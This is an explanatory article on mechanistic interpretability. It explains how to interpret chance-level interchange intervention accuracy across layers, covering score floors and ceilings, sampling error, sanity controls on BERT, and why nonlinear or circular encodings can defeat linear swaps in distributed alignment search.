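# Nonlinear encoding or distribution across layers: how to interpret chance-level interchange interventions

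## Interchange interventions and the flat chance-level result

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about the algorithm a trained neural network uses. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state into a run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

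When an interchange intervention works, it is good evidence that the network computes some intermediate quantity and then uses it. Failure is much harder to interpret. Sometimes a network does its task well, but interventions at every layer succeed no more often than chance. Researchers usually explain this by saying that the network encodes the quantity nonlinearly or spreads it over many layers. Either explanation could be true, but whether the failed experiment supports either one depends on what the researcher copied, where they copied it from, and how they scored the result.

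### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a vector for each token position. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position on its own.

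Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of looking at transformers, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) condenses it into one line, for position $t$ and layer $\ell$:

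$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a quantity that an early component writes can persist through many layers and still be read by a later component. Attention can also copy it to other token positions. To run an interchange intervention, an experimenter has to choose a layer, a token position, and either the residual stream itself or the output of a single component.

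### Causal models and swaps

Researchers first write their hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables and the rules by which they determine one another and the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis might be that the network computes the sum of $x$ and $y$, then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), this causal model outputs 6. If we replace its intermediate sum with 9, the value it has on the input (4, 5, 6), the causal model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores that sum somewhere, then copying the contents of that place from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) should make it output 12 as well.

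The base is the input the network is processing, here (1, 2, 3). The source is the input that supplies the copied state. Copying the state is called an interchange intervention, or swap for short.

A harder example comes from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The task is two-digit addition, and the hypothesis is that the language model uses the method children learn at school. A variable called "carry" is 1 if the two units digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The causal model computes the last digit of the answer from the units digits alone, and the rest by adding the tens digits and the carry.

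In this example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. Setting the base's carry to the source's value leaves the last digit at 2 but lowers the tens digit from 4 to 3, so the causal model outputs 32. To test the network, a researcher runs it on the source and records the state at the chosen site. The researcher then runs it on the base, replaces all or part of the state at that site with the recorded values, and runs the remaining layers.

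Only an output of 32 counts as a success. The network will still output 42 if the swap transfers nothing, and 77 if it transfers the source's entire answer. The standard score treats these two failures alike, even though the first transfers too little and the second too much.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

That score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs $(b, s)$ and a variable $V$,

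$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathcal{N}_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output on the base after $V$ takes its value from the source, $\mathcal{N}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

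An experiment that fails to transfer the variable rarely has an IIA of 0. In about half of randomly drawn pairs of addition problems, the base and the source have the same carry, so the causal model predicts no change and a swap that does nothing counts as a success. Each experiment therefore has a floor, the IIA it would reach without transferring the variable. It also has a ceiling, because a network that gets a sum wrong before a swap is unlikely to give the predicted answer after it. Mueller and colleagues deal with the ceiling by discarding every pair in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly.

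### Distributed alignment search

Copying the whole vector at a site copies every variable it encodes. For the residual stream from 30 + 47, that may include the digits of both numbers as well as the carry. To copy only one variable, the experimenter has to decide which part of the vector that variable occupies.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly the obvious choice, a group of individual coordinates, can fail, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and computes whether both are true. Its weights rotate the input pair by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of both inputs. It then adds the two units, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

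This network makes no mistakes, yet an interchange intervention on it can fail. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, we can try to transfer the first input by copying the first hidden unit. The causal model predicts "true", but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "false". If we undo the 20-degree rotation before the swap and redo it afterwards, the network computes 0.08 and outputs "true". The network encoded the variable in directions that were not aligned with individual hidden units. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative verdict spurious because it depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

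In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it:

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights change.
2. Run it on the source and on the base, and take the hidden vector at the chosen site from each run.
3. Multiply both vectors by the same rotation matrix.
4. Replace $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with the corresponding coordinates of the rotated source vector.
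5. Rotate the result back, put it in place, and let the network finish the base run.
6. Compare the output with the one the causal model predicts, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source vectors, $R$ for the rotation, and $P_k$ for the operation that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, steps 3 to 5 put this vector into the base run:

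$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(I - P_k)\,R\,h_b + P_k\,R\,h_s\right]$$

The experimenter chooses the intervention size $k$. DAS then searches for a rotation that works well, rather than testing one guess about where in the vector the variable lies. A low score means that even the best rotation it found failed.

However, it searches only among rotations. This assumes, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) states openly, that after the right rotation each variable sits in its own block of coordinates, and an experimenter can exchange one block without changing the others. Geometrically, this means the variables occupy linear subspaces at right angles to one another. A variable that fits this description has a linear encoding. It has a nonlinear encoding if no linear subspace can be swapped to change that variable while leaving the others alone.

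In theory, the alignment map, the function applied before the swap and undone after it, can be any invertible function, linear or not. Geiger and colleagues remarked in 2023 that their method would make sense for nonlinear maps, though these would be harder to implement efficiently. Most researchers have still used linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features linearly.

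The word "linear" is also used for probes, where it means something weaker. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a variable from hidden states, without changing the network's run. If a linear probe can read the carry from the residual stream, then information about the carry is present there in a form that a flat boundary can separate. But the network may not use that information, and a swap along the probe's direction may change other things too. Geiger, Lu and colleagues showed the first possibility in 2021 by constructing a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. A probe can therefore succeed at a site where every swap fails, which is one reason failed swaps are puzzling.

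### What a layer sweep looks like

Researchers don't know beforehand which layer holds a variable, so they usually run DAS at each layer and plot IIA against depth. IIA normally varies across layers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. In between, hypotheses that the network had added two of the numbers reached intermediate scores, with the highest for the pair $x$ and $y$.

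*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a steeper curve. Swapping the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction gives an IIA of 0 at layers 0 to 2. In the larger models, IIA then climbs to between 0.92 and 0.98 at the best layer. This is close to the models' ordinary accuracy on the same examples, which is about as high as IIA could go.

A flat result has no such climb: IIA stays near its floor at every layer tested. The 2023 DAS paper contains a small and instructive one. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a task with four objects, where the answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The network solved it perfectly. They then tested three causal models, each of which also solves the task perfectly, differing only in the intermediate variables. With two possible answers, guessing gives about 0.5.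 For one of the configurations, with 16 hidden units and an intervention size of 8, the scores were:

| Intermediate variable in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The bottom row is flat, staying between 0.49 and 0.55 in every configuration they tried. Their explanation is that the causal model in that row was wrong, because the network had learned to represent whether the objects in a pair were equal, not which objects they were. This explanation involves neither nonlinearity nor distribution. The other two rows are just as flat at layer 3, so a researcher who tested only that layer would have rejected a hypothesis that layer 1 supports perfectly.

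### The two-way reading of a low score

Mechanistic Validity, a website about evaluating claims about neural circuits, gives the simplest version of the usual interpretation of a flat result. According to its reference page *E01 — Distributed Alignment Search & IIA*, low IIA means that the variable is "either nonlinearly encoded or distributed across layers". Further down the page, a table for interpreting scores lists only nonlinear encoding as the meaning of an IIA of about 0.5 everywhere, and recommends nonlinear extensions. The page gives no reason for leaving out distribution across layers.

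The page makes other errors about the literature. It lists the paper by Sutter and colleagues as "Nonlinear Causal Abstractions" and dates it to 2023, two years too early. It describes the swap backwards, with coordinates from the base replacing those of the source. It also credits Sutter and colleagues with proposing nonlinear extensions, when their main result is a warning about them. They show that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

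More careful researchers offer the same two explanations, but they hedge. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could recover carry information from a language model but swaps could not reliably control it. Dalton names distributed computation and nonlinear representation as possible reasons, then adds that the null results cannot distinguish these from badly chosen sites, failed optimisation or a mistaken idea of the carry. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) lists "distributed or nonlinear codes" among the untested explanations for a possible gap between two kinds of intervention. Mueller and colleagues, whose carry swaps did poorly, suggest that the carry may be encoded nonlinearly or that there may be no carry variable, and do not mention distribution.

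The two explanations call for different experiments. If the encoding is nonlinear, the site may be right and the rotation unsuitable, so the next step is to try a more flexible alignment map at the same site, with the warning from Sutter and colleagues in mind. If the variable is distributed, the rotation may be fine, but changing one site leaves copies of the old value at others. Testing this requires swapping several sites together. A more flexible map at a single site would not reach the other copies, and might still raise the score for reasons unrelated to the carry.

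An IIA of 0.5 at every layer is compatible with both explanations, but it can also occur when neither applies, as in the network in the table above. On this point, the website's methodological rules are sounder than its score table. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* treats an example IIA of 0.48 at one component as only a measurement. It says that what the measurement is evidence for "cannot be answered from the score alone", and that answering this requires baselines from random vectors and an untrained model, a control on another task, and a count of how often the result repeats across random seeds.

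## What counts as chance, and which causes to rule out first

The IIA that counts as chance depends on the input pairs. A swap that has no effect scores 0.5 on some sets of pairs but 0.75 or 0.07 on others, so 0.5 is not always chance, although people often call it that. A researcher can calculate this baseline from the input pairs before running any swaps.

### Floors set by the input pairs

As in the carry example, a swap can fail by transferring nothing, which leaves the base's ordinary answer, or everything, which gives the source's. If the network answers both inputs correctly, we can compute what each failure would score from the causal model alone:

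$$F_{\text{nothing}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}(b)\right] \qquad F_{\text{everything}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(b)$ and $\mathcal{H}(s)$ are the causal model's outputs on the base and the source without any swap.

Suppose we swap the first input in the small network that computes whether two inputs are both true, and each input is true half the time. The swap should change the base's output only if the two runs disagree about the first input and the base's second input is true. Each of these happens half the time, so the output should change in a quarter of the pairs, and a swap that does nothing scores 0.75. By the same reasoning, a swap that copies everything also scores 0.75.

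A swap can also damage the network so that it gives the same answer for every input. The network's score is then the share of pairs for which the causal model predicts that answer. The table gives all three floors for this task and two others from the previous section, assuming that the two objects in each pair are equal half the time and that the numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 10.

| Task and swapped variable | Nothing copied | Everything copied | Always the commonest answer |
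|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of objects: whether the first pair is equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both inputs true: the first input | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sum of three numbers: the sum of the first two | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.075 |

An IIA of 0.5 is exactly chance in the top row, worse than not intervening in the middle row, and a substantial success in the bottom row.

The copy-everything floor is exact only at some sites. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that swapping the whole state reproduces the source's output if everything that distinguishes the two runs has to pass through the site. All the token positions of one layer form such a site when the two inputs have the same length, and so does the last layer's output at the final position. At a single position in the middle of the network, a whole-vector swap may only partly reproduce the source's output, because later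 layers still use the base's other positions. Researchers have to measure the floor at such a site by running that swap.

Choosing better pairs lowers the floors. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) builds every pair so that the predicted output differs from the base's original output, which puts the do-nothing floor at zero. The copy-everything floor can still be high. In the both-inputs-true task, only pairs with base (false, true) and source (true, false) expose both failures, because both ordinary answers are "false" and the causal model predicts "true". Only 1 in 16 randomly drawn pairs is of this kind. If a test set contained only these pairs, a swap that made the network always output "true" would score 1, so the set also needs some pairs for which the causal model predicts "false".

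### Ceilings and the normalised score

Two IIA scores with different floors or ceilings are hard to compare until we put them on one scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means that the swap did no better than the floor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give numbers for this formula in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to say "yes" if a price lies between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. Alpaca gets 85% of these right, so the ceiling is 0.85. They tested four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly. Two check the price against one or both boundaries, one uses the midpoint of the price range, and one treats the range as a single unit. To estimate the floor, they replaced the learned rotation with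 a random one. IIA was about 0.50 for the two boundary models and 0.60 for the other two, because the predicted answer flips less often in those two.

A raw IIA of 0.60 therefore normalises to (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.29 for a boundary model, which is a weak effect, and to 0 for the other models. The best scores that Wu and colleagues found were 0.90 and 0.86 for the boundary models, which normalise to 1.14 and 1.03, and 0.70 and 0.72 for the other models, which normalise to 0.40 and 0.48.

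A normalised score can exceed 1 because task accuracy only estimates the ceiling. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than before. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca had answered wrongly, their best IIA was 0.71. Training the rotation can also push the output further than the network itself would. In one small model, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped a single direction learned by DAS just before the output, and the model's preference between two answers shifted about three times as far as when they swapped the whole state. Most such excesses disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so a normalised score above 1 is no better evidence than a score of 1.

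### Exact answers and partial effects

The chance level can be almost zero when answers are long numbers. Dalton tested carry swaps in two versions of a language model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all post-training. In every pair, the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap that does nothing always fails. A random guess at a four-digit number is right about once in 9,000 tries. Copying the source's answer would help only if the two sums were nearly the same.

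On 64 held-out pairs, the two models gave the complete predicted answer in 1.6% and 12.5% of cases (one and eight pairs). Chance level here is near zero rather than 50%, so the eight successes are probably a real but small effect, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 23%. Chance level is this low because of both the length of the answer and how Dalton chose the pairs. If pairs were drawn at random, the predicted sum would often equal the base's own sum, so chance level for the carry task of Mueller and colleagues needs its own calculation.

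A strict score can also miss a partial effect. The 2024 paper *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* discusses an experiment in which a language model chooses between two names. One swap had an IIA of only 4.2%, but a graded measure showed that it cut the model's preference by 46.7%. On average, the answer changes only when that figure passes 100%, so the swap usually weakened the preference without reversing it. Dalton looked for a similar partial effect by copying the whole state at eight token positions but found none. The swap changed the log-probability of the predicted digit, relative to that of the original digit, by an average of −0.006 and −0.016 in the two models.

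Sorting the wrong answers can also show what a swap did. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) covers a task in which a model picks the larger of two numbers. In one example, the original prompt had 99 and 61, and the altered prompt had 12 and 61. After an intervention at the first number, the model answered 12, which is wrong for both prompts. Under IIA, this is a failure, just as an unchanged 61 would be, but the intervention clearly affected something the model uses.

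### Sampling error

Even with the right floor, a finite test set gives a noisy estimate. If a swap's true success rate is $p$ and we test $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of IIA is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true rate of 0.5, this gives:

| Pairs tested | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
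| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

With 50 pairs, a score of 0.60 at one layer is not evidence of a weak effect, and a score of 0.50 does not rule one out.

Sampling error is more misleading in a layer sweep, because people look at the highest score. If all 32 layers of a model had a true IIA of 0.5 and independent errors, the best layer would score about 0.60 on average with 100 pairs, and about 0.53 with 1,000. Researchers usually test every layer on the same pairs, so the errors are correlated and the best score is somewhat less inflated. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of pairs and measure its IIA on another.

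The formula also overstates precision if the pairs share inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz often test a pair in both directions, swapping base and source, and treat the two tests as one unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

### Sanity checks on BERT

Calculated floors account only for failures we can describe in advance. DAS searches for a rotation that raises IIA, so it might also find some less obvious way to score well. An experimenter can check for this by running the whole search in a setting where there is nothing to find.

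*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, describes such tests on BERT, an older 12-layer language model. The tests repeat an experiment by Geiger and colleagues in which BERT reads two sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and decides whether the first implies the second. Negation reverses the answer. The causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether one word implies the other. BERT was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and the rotation at layer 9 was trained on 24,000, using three random seeds. The best seed gave an IIA of 0.952.

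The author then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Network | What DAS had to match | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | The correct causal model | 0.952 |
| BERT with random weights | The correct causal model | 0.360 to 0.393 |
| Trained BERT | The correct causal model's outputs in shuffled order | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT | A causal model with two random variables | 0.503 |

Random weights keep BERT's architecture but remove everything it learned, so this control shows how well DAS can score from the architecture alone. Shuffling the outputs keeps the trained network and the input pairs but breaks the link between each pair and its correct answer. With shuffled outputs, DAS could not fit even the training data, and its training loss ended at 680, compared with 77 for the correct causal model. A good score would have meant that the rotation was flexible enough to fit almost anything. The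 random variables test whether DAS can find a place in the network for a variable unrelated to the sentences.

The random-weight scores are surprisingly low, since a useless swap should still produce the right answer about half the time on a balanced two-answer task. The author describes them as "well below chance" but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is the scoring formula. The post reports task performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A network that always gives the same answer has an F1 of 0.667 for that answer and 0 for the other, an average of 0.333. BERT scored exactly 0.333 on the task after the author randomised its upper layers. If the IIA figures use the same formula, the floor for the random network is 0.333 rather than 0.5, and DAS scored slightly above it.

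The controls provide a measured floor to compare a flat result against. A trained network that scored 0.50 at every layer would look like it was at chance by itself, but it would be above the floor if the same procedure gave 0.36 with random weights.

The author also randomised BERT from the top down. IIA barely changed (0.947) when only the final classifier was randomised. When layer 11 was randomised as well, BERT's task score fell to 0.333, but IIA was still 0.682. Once the randomisation reached layer 7, IIA was down to 0.350. DAS could evidently still steer a network that no longer did the task, which is another reason not to treat task accuracy as a strict upper limit on IIA.

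These controls use targets that are obviously wrong, as the author points out. Plausible rivals are harder to reject: the two weaker causal models of Alpaca scored 0.70 and 0.72, well above their floor of 0.60, although Wu and colleagues judged them inaccurate. Larger networks also give DAS more ways to inflate IIA. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise IIA on a random network if the hidden layer was much wider than the input, and nonlinear maps can raise it much further. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on a random 7-billion-parameter network, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token position, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. At positions that scored near chance, the swap pushed the network towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them.

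### A sweep that is not flat

All of the controls so far should produce low scores. An experimenter with a flat result also needs a control that should produce a high score. Without it, the cause could be a mistake in the code, such as copying from the wrong layer or comparing the output with the wrong answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, whose layer sweep appeared in the previous section, tested whether language models process common and rare words differently. The researchers sorted words into bands by frequency. The models saw five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to predict the target. Swaps between frequency bands worked as well as swaps within one, which could have meant that the method was insensitive to differences. To check, the researchers took two examples from the same band with different targets, copied the whole residual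 stream at the final position from one to the other, and counted how often the model gave the source's target.

An intervention that changes nothing would score 0 here, because the targets differ. The scores of 0 at layers 0 to 2 therefore suggest that the final position did not yet hold anything that determined the target. The same code produced peaks of 0.92 to 0.98 in the four larger models, so it could give a high score where it should.

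The proof by Tanyel and Ayvaz suggests an even simpler check. If we copy the last layer's whole output at the final position from the source run into the base run, the network must predict the source's next token every time. If it doesn't, the code has a bug. Neither check involves a learned rotation, so passing them doesn't show that DAS can isolate a single variable.

### Other ordinary causes of a flat result

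Once the code works and the floor is right, several possibilities remain that have nothing to do with nonlinear encoding or distribution across layers.

The model may not do the task well enough. In the frequency study, the smallest model answered only 30% to 67% of the examples correctly, depending on the band, and its IIA peaked at 0.47. Researchers can check this by measuring accuracy on the exact prompts used for the swaps, in the same format, and recalculating IIA using only the pairs where the model gets both inputs right.

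The input pairs may be uninformative. If the causal model predicts no change in output for most of them, a perfect swap and a useless one will score almost the same. A researcher can count the pairs whose predicted output differs from both the base's output and the source's, and report IIA on those separately. If only 20 of 1,000 test pairs meet this condition, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,000.

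The token position may be wrong. Wu and colleagues found strong evidence of the boundary checks at one token shortly after the price. The scores dropped sharply at the next four tokens and were high again at the final token. A sweep through every layer at one of those four tokens could easily have missed the variable. To find the right position, we can choose pairs of inputs that differ only in what determines the variable, then copy the whole vector from one input to the other at each position in turn. If the output never changes, the model is not using that position to carry the variable.

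The variable may be absent because the network gets from the inputs to the answer without computing it. We can test this by swapping the values the variable would be computed from. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found what looked like a perfect representation of whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation inside that representation isolated the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so they concluded that BERT was storing the two words and not the relation between them. If swaps of the variable stay at chance in another network, but the values it would be computed from can be swapped separately up to the layer where the final answer appears, the variable may not exist at any layer.

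The causal model may be wrong in some other way, such as by combining the right quantities in the wrong order. Researchers can check for this by testing rival causal models at the same sites, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca. A causal model can also be right for only some inputs, which an average hides. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to find those inputs. It sorts pairs of inputs by whether the swap succeeds in both directions, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. If nearly all pairs within a group pass this test, that would suggest that the network uses the hypothesised algorithm for that group and something else for the rest.

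Finally, the search for the rotation may have failed. Comparing IIA on the training pairs with IIA on held-out pairs helps show how. If the training score is high and the held-out score is low, the rotation has overfitted the training pairs. This is a real risk in large models. Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs, and a full rotation of a 4,096-dimensional vector is a matrix with 16.8 million entries. If both scores are low, either the optimiser got stuck or there was no suitable rotation to find. Dalton's scores on the pairs used for tuning, 3.1% and 9.4%, are close to the held-out scores, but we can't tell from this which problem occurred, because Dalton didn't fit the rotation to either set.

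Trying several seeds helps detect an optimiser that gets stuck. The three seeds in the BERT replication gave 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952, a noticeable spread for an experiment that worked. Geiger et al. and Wu et al. each ran three seeds and reported the best. This is reasonable when the question is whether a good rotation exists, as long as the controls get the same number of attempts.

The most direct test of the search is to train a rotation for a variable we already know the site encodes, such as one of the input numbers, with the same number of pairs and the same settings. If DAS can't find that variable, its failure to find the carry is very weak evidence that the carry is absent. If it can, the site and training procedure work for at least an easy case, though the carry may still be harder to find. Wu and colleagues warn that even a thorough search can miss a variable encoded in a highly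 nonlinear way.

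## How a nonlinear encoding defeats a linear swap

A nonlinear encoding can keep IIA at chance even when the intervention targets the right site and the search finds the best rotation. An example with two numbers shows how.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a site holds two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. We want to swap the concept $c = z_1z_2$, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. The rest of the network outputs the pair $(c, d)$, where $d = z_2$. After the swap, $c$ should have the source's value and $d$ should keep the base's.

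Let the base be (+1, +1), so that $c$ and $d$ are both +1. Let the source be (+1, −1), so that $c$ and $d$ are both −1. The causal model predicts $c = -1$ and $d = +1$. The network gives that output only if the site holds $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = +1$. But $z_1$ is +1 in both runs, so copying coordinates from one run to the other cannot make it −1.

Counting all 16 combinations of base and source gives these scores:

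| Coordinates copied | $c$ is right when | $d$ is right when | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the runs share $c$ | always | 0.50 |
| $z_1$ | the runs share $z_2$ | always | 0.50 |
| $z_2$ | the runs share $z_1$ | the runs share $z_2$ | 0.25 |
| Both | always | the runs share $z_2$ | 0.50 |

The do-nothing floor and the copy-everything floor are both 0.50, and copying $z_1$ does no better.

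DAS would also search directions that mix the two coordinates. If the network reads only the signs of the two numbers, the best directions are tilted between 22.5 and 45 degrees from the $z_1$ axis and get 10 of the 16 combinations right, an accuracy of 0.625. So even a textbook nonlinear encoding can score a little above the floor, because a swap along a tilted direction sometimes lands in the right quadrant by chance.

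Suppose that before the swap we apply an alignment map that turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1z_2,\, z_2)$. We can undo it by multiplying the first coordinate by the second, since $z_2^2 = 1$. In the example, the base stays at (+1, +1) and the source becomes (−1, −1). Copying the first coordinate gives (−1, +1), and undoing the map leaves (−1, +1) at the site, which produces the correct output. The same steps work for all 16 combinations, so IIA is 1. We chose this map by hand, but learning one from data raises the problem that Sutter and colleagues warned about.

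Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a circuit with the same structure. It does the task with two pairs of objects, answering "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One unit records whether the first pair is equal, and another records the final answer. If we code true as +1 and false as −1, the product of these two units is +1 when the second pair is equal and −1 when it is unequal, although no single unit encodes this. A map like ours therefore turns the circuit into one that compares each pair separately. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that the original circuit implements that algorithm, given how complicated the corresponding interventions are.

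### Reading a concept and swapping it

Suppose the network no longer needs $d$ and outputs only $c$. Copying both coordinates now succeeds every time, because it brings over the source's $c$, and the output depends on nothing else. This is an ordinary linear swap, with no rotation and an intervention size of 2.

A linear probe still can't decode $c$. The four possible states are the corners of a square, with $c = +1$ at the ends of one diagonal and $c = -1$ at the ends of the other. A straight line can put at most three of the four corners on the correct side. A logistic probe, the usual choice, does worse. When it is trained on equal numbers of all four states, it ends up with zero weights, so its accuracy is at chance even though IIA is 1.

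A linear swap may therefore still move a concept that no linear probe can read. DAS fails when the concept shares its dimensions with something that must stay fixed. Both versions of the example have identical states at the site and differ only in what the output is required to be. Whether an encoding is nonlinear, in the sense used here, depends partly on what else the network does with those dimensions.

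A flat sweep is therefore worth repeating with larger intervention sizes. If the concept has a subspace to itself, IIA should rise once the swap is large enough to cover it. If the concept shares every dimension with something else, a larger swap will move the output from the base's answer towards the source's without producing the predicted answer in between.

### Circles and helices

A linear swap can handle circular codes, although people often cite them as evidence of nonlinear encoding. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They tested whether two models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B correctly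 answered 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues located the plane containing the circle, moved the point from one day to another, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral reads the day from the angle. Their intervention had a better chance of changing the answer than an ordinary swap, which leaves the base's values in the other dimensions, which may hold a backup copy of the day.

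Engels and colleagues call such a feature linear in the sense that a small linear subspace contains it, but nonlinear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Only the first sense matters for DAS, as long as the intervention size is at least 2.

With an intervention size of 1, the swap fails because it copies only one of the two coordinates that encode the day. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0). Wednesday is then at 103 degrees, or (−0.22, 0.97). If we copy only Wednesday's second coordinate into Monday, we get (1, 0.97), which is at 44 degrees and closest to Tuesday, at 51 degrees. If we copy only the first coordinate, we get (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre of the circle and far from every day. A researcher who tested only one-dimensional swaps might blame a nonlinear encoding when the intervention size was too small.

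Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line contains. When they averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting, helix-like curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A linear probe still predicted the count after the first layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

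Changing the count within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. This shows that a linear subspace can contain a strongly curved code and that an intervention on the subspace can control that code. Gurnee and colleagues intervened at three neighbouring layers and two token positions at once, however, so a swap at a single site might not have been enough. Researchers have also reported helical codes for numbers in addition tasks.

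Curvature causes more trouble when we move only part of the way from one value to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between the average states for pairs of weekdays, months, letters or ages, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the neighbouring values in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the middle it sometimes went mostly to unrelated words. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar distortion in a model estimating a bell curve. Steering it in a straight line towards a new mean also made its predicted distribution much too wide.

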